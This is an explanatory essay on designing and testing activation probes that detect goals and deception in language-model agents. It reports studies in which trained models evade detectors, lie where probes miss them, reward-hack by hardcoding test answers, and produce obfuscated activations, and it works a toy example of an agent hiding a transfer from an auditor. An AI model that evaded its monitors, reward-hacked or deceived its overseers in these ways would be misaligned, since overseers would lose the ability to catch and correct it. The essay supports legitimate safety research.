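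Suppose the bank's agent sends Rosa's savings to Martin's account in 28 of 30 runs. It may be trying to pay Martin, or it may believe that the account is Rosa's. The bank could add a line to the agent's records stating that the account belongs to Martin, then run the agent another 30 times. If the agent now makes the transfer in only two runs, it was probably mistaken about the account. If it still makes the transfer in 28, a mistaken belief about the account can't explain the transfers, provided the agent read the line and believed it.

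## How can the desired invariances be built into a detector?

The two lists in a specification can also help build the detector. The simplest way is to add examples of the listed changes to the training data, as Kumar did with styles. Other methods restrict what the probe can read. Each depends on an assumption about how the model stores its goals and the nuisances, which are features such as style that shouldn't affect the verdict.

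### Contrasting two kinds of edit

One approach is to look for directions in activation space along which activations shift when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) start from a sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" and make one set of edits that preserves its meaning ("Which language holds official status in France?") and another that changes it ("What is the national currency of France?"). The shift for each edit is the edited sentence's activation minus the original's.

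They then summarise each set of shifts in a covariance matrix, S_sp for the meaning-preserving edits and S_sc for the meaning-changing ones. If v is a direction of length 1, v·(S_sp v) is the average squared shift along v. The useful directions are solutions of

S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Each solution v has its own λ, which is the ratio

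λ = v·(S_sc v) / [v·(S_sp v) + ε]

A high λ means that the activation changes a lot along that direction when the meaning changes and little when it doesn't. The method keeps the directions with the highest λ and removes the rest of the activation.

To build a goal detector, we would replace the two sets with edits that preserve the goal and edits that change it. Suppose activations have three directions, ε = 0.01, S_sp = diag(4, 0.25, 0) and S_sc = diag(4, 1, 0), where "diag" means a diagonal matrix with the listed entries.

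| Direction | Average squared shift, goal preserved | Average squared shift, goal changed | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4/4.01 ≈ 1.00 | Dropped |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/0.26 ≈ 3.85 | Kept |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0/0.01 = 0 | Dropped |

The first direction moves the most, but it moves just as much under a paraphrase as under a change of goal, so the second is a better guide to the goal.

The method drops the third direction only because none of the listed edits moved it. If that direction encodes whether the agent is hiding a transfer from an auditor, and nobody thought to list an edit that changes this, the detector will miss the change. A probe on the full activation might have caught it. Directions that no edit moves are also common. Dasgupta and colleagues used ten edits of each kind to find their directions, and those edits can produce shifts in at most 20 independent directions,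 while activations have thousands.

The choice of ε also affects the ranking. Suppose one goal-changing edit moves the third direction slightly, with an average squared shift of 0.04, and no paraphrase moves it. The direction then ranks first if ε is 0.01, which makes λ 4, but last if ε is 0.1, which makes λ 0.4.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on 1,400 groups of sentences and nine language models. They replaced the kept part of one sentence's activation with the kept part of another's and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities as KL divergence. The average change was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the model, when the other sentence was a paraphrase, and between 0.34 and 0.43 when it came from the same group but had a different meaning. But swapping the discarded part also changed the outputs, even between paraphrases, so that part probably still contains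 some meaning.

It is uncertain how well this would work for goals. The paper's practical test was to identify which language model had produced a set of activations. The paper also found separate directions for each group of sentences, whereas a detector needs a single set that works for all texts. The detector's specification, rather than meaning, would also have to determine which edits go in each of the two sets, so for the bank, replacing Martin with another outsider belongs in S_sp.

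### Choosing among principal components

The contrast method requires someone to list the relevant edits. Yoo and Skapars instead tried to choose directions using only the role-play examples used to train their deception probe. They took the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then looked for a subset of these on which a probe trained on role-play would also detect other kinds of deception.

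For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest, and described the difference. It then rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would likely carry over to new situations. No component was rated above 6, so Yoo and Skapars used the 19 that were rated 6 in two separate runs. To see how much better the choice of components could be, they also ran a search that used labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

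| Activations available to the probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an upper bound because it uses labels that an operator facing a new kind of deception does not have. The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to this bound for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

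Simpler rules for choosing components didn't work. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations, probably because they encoded details specific to role-play. Yoo and Skapars also retrained the role-play probe using only the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on sandbagging. The new probe did worse than chance on sandbagging, possibly because a component can be useful in both datasets even though high values go with deception in one and with honesty in the other.

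The method assumes that a component with a suitably general description will also behave generally. The insider-trading result supports this, but the evidence comes from one model and one source of training data. Yoo and Skapars also didn't test whether the model uses the components they selected.

### Removing a known nuisance

If a designer already knows what the detector should ignore, it may be easier to delete that information from the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard method. It proves that no linear classifier can detect a feature better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. To remove style, for example, formal and casual texts must have the same average. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance.

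The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In Lee and Kondor's example of policy errors, the method would change nothing, and a classifier that multiplies features would still work.

#### Deleting part of the signal

Removal can also damage the goal information if the nuisance and the goal are correlated. In the earlier toy activations, the goal is 0 or 1 and the style is −1 or 1. If half of the texts in each style are harmful, goal and style are uncorrelated. The formal texts then average (0.5, 1) and the casual ones (0.5, −1). These averages differ by (0, 2), so the method deletes style and leaves the goal intact.

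Now suppose that 80% of the formal texts are harmful but only 20% of the casual ones. The averages are (0.8, 1) and (0.2, −1), which differ by (0.6, 2). The only linear score with the same average for both styles, apart from multiples of it, is

score = goal − 0.3 × style

A harmless casual text now scores 0.3 and a harmful formal one 0.7, a gap of 0.4, compared with 1 on the goal feature alone. The score still depends on style, but in the opposite direction. If every harmful text is formal and every harmless one casual, the remaining score is goal − 0.5 × style, which equals 0.5 for both groups, so the removal has deleted everything that distinguished them.

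The error comes from equalising scores across styles overall, as in the role-play example with equal numbers of alarms. A designer can avoid it by measuring the effect of style only among texts that share a goal. Harmless formal and harmless casual texts differ by (0, 2) whatever the proportions. This method requires examples of both styles with the same goal, which is another reason to use matched pairs.

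In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose a projection that removes the nuisance but preserves the covariance between the activations and the label. When they removed gender from biographies and predicted whether the person was a professor, this projection gave better accuracy than *LEACE* as the correlation between gender and profession became stronger. But they also prove that if a designer retrains a linear classifier on the projected activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the classifier's predictions depend only on which directions the projection removed. In the toy case with 80% and 20%, such a classifier could do no better than goal − 0.3 × style after any projection that removes just (0.6, 2).

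#### Does the probe just count steps?

*Goal-Drift Probes* uses linear removal to check an existing detector. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B work through multi-step tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and trained probes to predict failure. A probe predicting failure three steps ahead had an AUROC of 0.989. Such a probe might partly rely on the step number, since an agent still working late in a run may be more likely to fail. So the researchers removed everything about the step number that a linear function could predict. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 in every layer, so a linear step count can't explain most of the result.

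The paper describes the signal as a sign that the agent is losing track of its objective. Another probe identified which type of task the agent was doing with 83.4% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the types), so the activations contain information about the task. The failure probe also works well on separately collected runs (0.88 to 0.91), but we would need examples of agents that fail while still pursuing the right goal to know whether it detects drift.

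#### Breaking the correlation in the data

A designer can also collect data in which a nuisance no longer predicts the label, instead of deleting the nuisance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes that detect whether a model is being tested or used normally. The usual training data contrast tests in benchmark format with ordinary requests in casual language, so a probe can separate them almost perfectly by format alone. The paper adds tests in casual language and ordinary requests in benchmark format. In the toy example, the equivalent is to make half of the texts in each style harmful.

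This is safer than removal because it doesn't require the nuisance to lie along a few directions. But someone has to write the missing combinations, and a high test score is convincing only for the formats in the data.

#### Reading past a typo

For some nuisances, it helps to change where the probe reads. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi) found that about three common typos per message cut the recall of a probe for prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in text that a model reads) by 12 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate. The probe read a single token. A typo strongly disturbs the activations at its own token, but less than 15% of the disturbance remains after about ten more tokens.

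David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed suffix after the user's message and had the probe read the activations there. The loss fell to 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when they instead added examples with typos to the training data. The suffix works because typos have a local effect. A change of style or language affects the whole message, so its effect may not fade at any later point.

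### Preferring features that the behaviour depends on

None of these methods requires the model to use the feature that the probe reads, so a probe may still rely on something that only accompanies the behaviour. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with a causal role are more reliable.

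Huang and colleagues wanted to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. An earlier study had found that language models can do this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that holds these intermediate results. They copied it from a new prompt into prompts that the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they would if the model were using this algorithm. If they did, the model was probably applying the algorithm to the new prompt as well, so its answer to that prompt was probably right.

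With prices in dollars, this method had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.955 for an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt. Changing the dollar sign to a lira sign lowered the method's score to 0.856 and the probe's to 0.627, so a test on dollars alone would have favored the detector that was less robust to the change. Over ten such changes in five tasks, the method did best in eight and beat the earlier approaches by 13.84% on average.

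The method needs a known algorithm to check against. Researchers know little about how the model answers questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and there the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better than the method did on unchanged questions (0.810 against 0.785). Goals are closer to the MMLU case, since nobody has a clear account of how a language model turns a goal into actions that could serve as the known algorithm. The method also has to run the model several times for each prompt, which removes much of the compute a probe would save.

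#### Detectable but not used

A probe can detect a feature well even when the model makes little use of it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed various sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False".

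| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score on real texts | 17.6% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing a larger set of 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of answers. The features most aligned with the probe had little effect on behaviour, partly because alignment ignores how strongly a feature is active. So a designer can't tell from the probe's weights alone which features affect the model's behaviour. But the probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the probe was reading something irrelevant.

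It also doesn't show that the probe had found an intention to deceive. At the 16-feature size, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and the answers became slightly less accurate overall. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is a lie.

#### Deleting a direction to test it

Ablation, which means removing a direction and observing the model's behaviour, is a common check on safety probes and can reveal a misleading one. In informal tests on Gemma-2, removing a direction calculated from the average activations of refusals and non-refusals raised the refusal rate by 3 points. Removing a direction corrected for variation within each group lowered the rate by 17 points, as expected if the model used that direction to refuse.

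*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing the direction a probe reads often leaves the information elsewhere in the activation. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy gives (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the model used the first copy, its behaviour breaks even though the information is still there. If it used the second, its behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y.

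Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even. Deleting one direction hardly affected the models' accuracy on that task, and a retrained probe read the value as well as before. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until probes could read little or nothing. Two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, fine-tuned for this task, lost 89% and 71% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by less than 3%.

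A designer who uses ablation should therefore retrain the probe afterwards to check whether the information is gone, and compare the result with that of random deletions of the same size. These checks are still incomplete, because the information may remain in a form that linear probes can't detect.

Rejecting every feature that fails the check would also be a mistake. A model that will delete files only after a certain date may already represent that plan, even though removing the representation would not change its outputs before that date. The check is informative only in situations where the goal affects what the model does.

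### One broad detector or several narrow ones?

A designer must also decide how many goals one detector should cover. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared general deception probes with probes for 16 specific types, including bluffing, concealment and evasion. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual sentences after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and trained each probe to tell the two conditions apart. For a concealment probe, for instance, the dishonest prompt was about concealment. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual sentences explained 2.5%.

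On ten deception datasets, a probe with a generic pair of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe separately for each dataset raised the average from the generic probe's 0.689 to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

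The researchers calculated the gain of 0.108 after picking each winner by its score on the dataset in question, which makes the winners look better than they are. For example, suppose 16 probes are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 16 measurements will be about 0.035 too high on average.

Two further tests suggest that the advantage isn't only luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. They also generated new examples of each type of deception, so they knew the right probe in advance. That probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the top three for only eight. Some types were easy to detect with many probes, which suggests that the probes partly detect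 a common signal.

False alarms from several narrow probes also add up. To guarantee a total false positive rate of at most 1% with five probes, a company has to limit each one to 0.2%, and each will then miss more true cases.

The broad probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained did far better than any of these averages, though on different tests and with far more varied training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on about 200 facts, so their results are better evidence about small probes trained on little data than about broad detectors in general. A developer with a well-defined threat and few examples has good reason to build a narrow probe. A developer who can't predict which kind of deception will occur needs either much more varied data or a set of narrow probes that together cover the specification. Without that coverage, an open lie could go undetected, because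 a probe for concealment may correctly not flag it.

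## Do the invariances hold when training or users push against the detector?

A test on randomly chosen matched pairs measures average-case invariance, the share of edits that leave the verdict correct. Worst-case invariance is much stricter and requires that no permitted edit changes the verdict. A detector under optimisation pressure, where a search or training process rewards a low detector score, needs something close to worst-case invariance.

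Suppose that 0.1% of all rewordings of "Move Rosa's savings into Martin's account" fail to set off the bank's alarm. The chance that 100 random rewordings include no failure is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so the detector will probably pass. The exceptions exist all the same, and a user who learns from each attempt may find one much sooner than random testing would.

For ordinary traffic, a developer can forecast rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this for harmful answers. If q is the probability that a query leads to a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a q above some limit τ is

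1 − P(q ≤ τ)ⁿ

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a test set of 309 queries in 25 paraphrases each, and estimates from 30% of these texts reliably predicted the risk among the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts for deployments too large to test, assuming that past queries are representative of future ones. These forecasts don't cover someone who is searching for an exception, because that person doesn't choose queries at random.

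The exceptions can also be surprisingly close. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes this argument for image classifiers, and the arithmetic is simple for a linear probe. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ in each of Qwen-7B's 3,584 activation values changes the verdict 0.1% of the time. Only the noise along the probe's own direction matters, and a normal distribution exceeds 3.09 standard deviations 0.1% of the time, so the activation lies 3.09σ from the threshold. But the noise as a whole typically has a length of √3584 × σ, or about 60σ. A movement about one-nineteenth as long would change the verdict if it went in the right direction, whereas 999 out of 1,000 random movements don't, because nearly all of their length lies in blind directions. (Users control only the text, so this doesn't measure how easily a real request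 gets through.)

Image classifiers trained to keep their verdict constant over a wider region ignored real changes from one digit to another, so widening the region is not a remedy by itself. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscated activations, internal states that look harmless to a detector while the behaviour is still harmful, could reduce a harmfulness probe's recall from 100% to 0%. Some probe designs held up better than others.

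Developers decide how to train the model, whether to use the detector in training, and when to retest the detector, but they can't control what users try.

### Detectors drift when the model changes

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after 12 kinds of routine update to the models. The probes detected four properties of prompts: harmful intent, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request that looks unsafe is actually unsafe. With six layers and five versions of each probe, the study made 2,520 comparisons.

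Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.

| Update | Comparisons | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
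| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization aims to preserve the model's outputs and seems to leave the activations mostly intact too, whereas fine-tuning has no such aim. The damage also varied by target, with large drops in probe performance in 57% of comparisons for personal information but only 8% for requests that merely look unsafe. AUROC can understate the loss. For the harmful-intent probe, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

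New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal into directions that the old probe ignored rather than erasing it. Duan also repaired the old probe without labels by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, as Lee and Kondor did from Mistral to Qwen. With the map, the old probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, or rose above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

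This repair suits labels that describe the prompt, as all four of Duan's do, but it could be dangerous for a goal detector. The map makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's on the same text, so the repaired probe gives roughly the score that the old model would have received. Suppose that fine-tuning has made a loyal agent disloyal. If the disloyalty shifts its activations in a similar way on every text, the repair can create excess invariance, because the map can remove this shift along with the harmless drift, and the detector will then still classify the agent as loyal.

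The speed of the drift varies a lot between studies. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models can still work after developers fine-tune the models on reasoning written by a stronger one. A measured change in the activations doesn't prove that a probe has failed, so the developer has to test the probe itself.

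It may also be possible to build probes that tolerate drift. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests anchored probes, which describe a text by how similar its activations are to those of fixed reference texts. These similarities stay the same if fine-tuning rotates the activations together. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests, the anchored probes lost less than 5 points on average in every setting and did substantially better than ordinary ones. This result comes from one small model, and rotation is only part of what training does. Undoing the rotation recovered only about half of the drift in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

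### Making the detector's score part of the reward

A developer might go further and train the model to lower its detector score, in the hope of making it honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) studies this in a coding task where reward hacking arises naturally. The model is rewarded for passing tests, which it can do by hardcoding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. This setting is more realistic than those of earlier studies, which rewarded models directly for harmful output.

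Training combined the task reward with two penalties. In general form,

objective = task reward − λ × detector score − β × KL

where KL is the divergence between the output probabilities of the current model and those of the original, and λ and β set the strength of the penalties. The model could end up honest, or it could still deceive in one of two ways. Either its activations no longer set off the detector, or it writes different deceptive text that the detector misses.

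Taufeeque and colleagues found that the change in activations came from drift during training and occurred with or without a detector penalty. The penalty encouraged only the change in text. They also show theoretically that this is what we should expect from policy gradient methods, the usual family of methods for this kind of training. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and R(x) the reward for it. The average reward is the sum of p(x) × R(x) over all texts. Because the detector reads the model's activations, a small change to the model can alter both factors:

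change in average reward = Σ [change in p(x)] × R(x) + Σ p(x) × [change in R(x)]

The first sum covers changes in which texts the model writes, and the second covers changes in how the detector scores the same texts. Policy gradient methods follow only the first sum. They make highly rewarded texts more likely, but they don't calculate how a change in activations would affect a text's score.

An honest solution is also a change in the text, so the detector penalty can lead to honesty. Taufeeque and colleagues got honest models when both λ and β were high enough. The conference version of their abstract says that such settings "reliably" produce honest models, while the version on FAR.AI's website says only that they can. But the KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the detector stays accurate. It limits changes in the outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that models with nearly the same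 output probabilities can have very different activations.

### Lie detectors that help to label the data

A less direct method uses the detector only to decide who reviews an answer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive ones recognise lies. A linear probe sends suspicious answers to the expensive reviewers. The paper uses about 65,000 examples, each with an honest and a deceptive answer, and trains the probe on 5% of them.

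In this set-up, an honest answer earns 1, a lie that the detector catches earns −1, and a lie that it misses earns 2. If the detector's recall is r, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2 × (1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

which is less than 1 whenever r is above one third. If models could not tell which lies would get through, then even a mediocre detector would make honesty the better choice.

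The results were much worse when the model learned from its own attempts. Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the better ones. When the detector's recall was below about 70%, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. Indiscriminate lying earns a reward of −0.1 at 70% recall, so the models had evidently learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. At 95% recall, one model lied in only 8% of its answers.

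Two other choices had a large effect:

- DPO, a method that learns from existing pairs of answers and never from the model's own attempts, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall. It gives the model little chance to discover what gets past the detector.
- A strong KL penalty brought the rate of lying under GRPO close to zero, even with a recall of about 70%. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

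Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with recall above 90%, a strong KL penalty, training methods that limit exploration, and a separate detector to check the result. They doubt that such strong KL penalties are practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been weakening them. Their starting models had already been through honesty training, which probably helped. They ran the detector on the original model's activations throughout, so their results cover changes in what the model writes but not drift in its activations.

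#### Larger models, and detectors trained on other data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. Larger models were easier to probe, and this outweighed any greater ability to exploit the detector's gaps. At a detector recall of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

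But 14% is still high for a detector that misses only 1% of the lies in its test data. If the model's lies resembled that data, at most 1% of its answers would be undetected lies, even if it lied every time. The recall a developer measures before training therefore overstates the recall on lies the model has learned to tell.

The method also wrongly flagged more honest answers when the detector's training data came from elsewhere. The table shows the share of honest answers wrongly flagged by detectors with 90% recall.

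| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

Of 100,000 honest answers, the expensive reviewers would have to read 300 in the best case and 67,000 in the worst. A detector trained on text by other models had a similar problem with answers written by the model being trained. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the honest answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. The remedy is to train the detector on the same kind of answers as the model, which requires reliable labels for those answers.

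All of these lies contradict something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text can easily spot them and would outperform a probe. The experiments show how training responds to a detector, but they don't test the hidden aims that a developer would most want a detector to find.

### Training directly against a probe

Some methods do follow the second sum in the formula. They calculate how to change the activations so that the probe's score falls, and adjust the model accordingly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares doing this with a frozen probe and with a probe that is refitted to the model's current activations after each training step.

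After training against a frozen probe, the models no longer triggered it but still complied with harmful requests. Refitting the probe during training greatly reduced harmful compliance in two models that rarely refused requests, and it raised Qwen3-14B's honesty on the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The directions a frozen probe can't detect stay fixed, so the easiest way to satisfy it is to move the signal into them. Repeated refitting keeps blocking this by changing which directions the probe can detect.

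But the probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harmfulness explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted them as innocent, and many of their answers were broken text. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

New linear probes fitted after training still worked. Their AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99 for honesty and between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness before training. This is evidence against the idea that repeated refitting makes a model impossible to probe, at least after training of this length.

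Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had already found that keeping probes out of training doesn't protect them. They used DPO to make a 1-billion-parameter model less toxic, selecting the preferred answers with either a text classifier or probes. With the text classifier, probes that had played no part in training ended with an AUROC of 0.866, and newly trained ones reached only 0.770. With a single probe, the figures were 0.938 and 0.926. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to preserve the features a probe reads to learn preferences based on that probe. They ran the experiment only once and the results are noisy, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

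### Should detectors stay out of training?

The main argument for keeping detectors out of training is that they can then serve as an independent check. Suppose that 100 runs of a company's training method produce 20 honest models, 64 dishonest models that the detector catches, and 16 dishonest models that it misses. For simplicity, assume that honest models always pass. If the company trains against the detector until every model passes, the outcome depends on what happens to the 64 that would have been caught.

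| What happens to the 64 models that the detector would catch | Honest models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| The company discards them | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Training makes all of them evade the detector | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Training makes half honest and half evasive | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Training makes all of them honest | 84 of 100 (84%) |

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* assumes that training divides the 64 models that failed in the same proportion as those that already passed, 20 honest to 16 dishonest. The chance of an honest model then rises from 20% to 56%, but the chance of an undetected dishonest one also rises, from 16% to 44%. Training is therefore a bad choice if the undetected dishonest model is the real danger.

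A company that simply restarts until a model passes ends up with the same 44%, so it gains little by keeping the detector out of training. The benefit comes from the 64 failures, which show that the company's method usually produces dishonest models and needs to change.

The case for training with a detector is that, without one, training can teach the model to lie, because reviewers may reward convincing lies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues for using some imperfect measures of good behaviour in training and choosing carefully which to keep for evaluation. The experiments partly support this, since training with detectors produced mostly honest models when recall was high and the KL penalty was strong.

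Those conditions are realistic only if the developer can measure recall on the model's own lies. That may be possible for factual lies about a known document. For hidden goals, researchers lack enough reliably labelled examples, so a developer can't tell whether recall is 95% or 57%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, 95% recall produced a mostly honest model, while 57% produced one that lied in 93% of its answers. It therefore seems reasonable to use a well-tested lie detector for labelling, with a strong KL penalty, but keep goal detectors out of training for now.

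### What fresh and held-out detectors can show

After training, a developer can fit a new probe to check whether the information is still in the activations, as after an ablation. The new probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* learned from the same kind of labelled examples as the original ones. Their success shows that the trained model still distinguishes honest from dishonest text when it reads such examples, but not that the probes would catch a new kind of deception by the model itself. To test that, the developer would need correctly labelled cases of the new behaviour, and a model that has learned to mislead the detector may also have learned to mislead the people who label its answers.

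A held-out detector, which plays no part in training, avoids some of this. If the detector used in training shows an improvement and the held-out one doesn't, the developer has reason to suspect evasion. But agreement between them is reassuring only if they would fail for different reasons. In informal tests with Qwen3-8B on a coding task, training against a text monitor sometimes made deception probes less accurate, and training against a probe made text monitors less accurate. In one run, a strong text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810 even though the model was trained against a different, weaker monitor. The strong monitor still detected the cheating but also rated honest code as suspicious. These tests involved one model and few runs, so we don't know how large such effects would be elsewhere.

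In other runs, the scores for cheating fell but stayed above those for honest work. A new threshold can fix this. It also helps to run the held-out detector a few times during training. The decline was usually gradual, so an early check can catch it before the detector becomes useless. But each time the developer changes the training to get a better result from the held-out detector, that detector becomes a little less independent.
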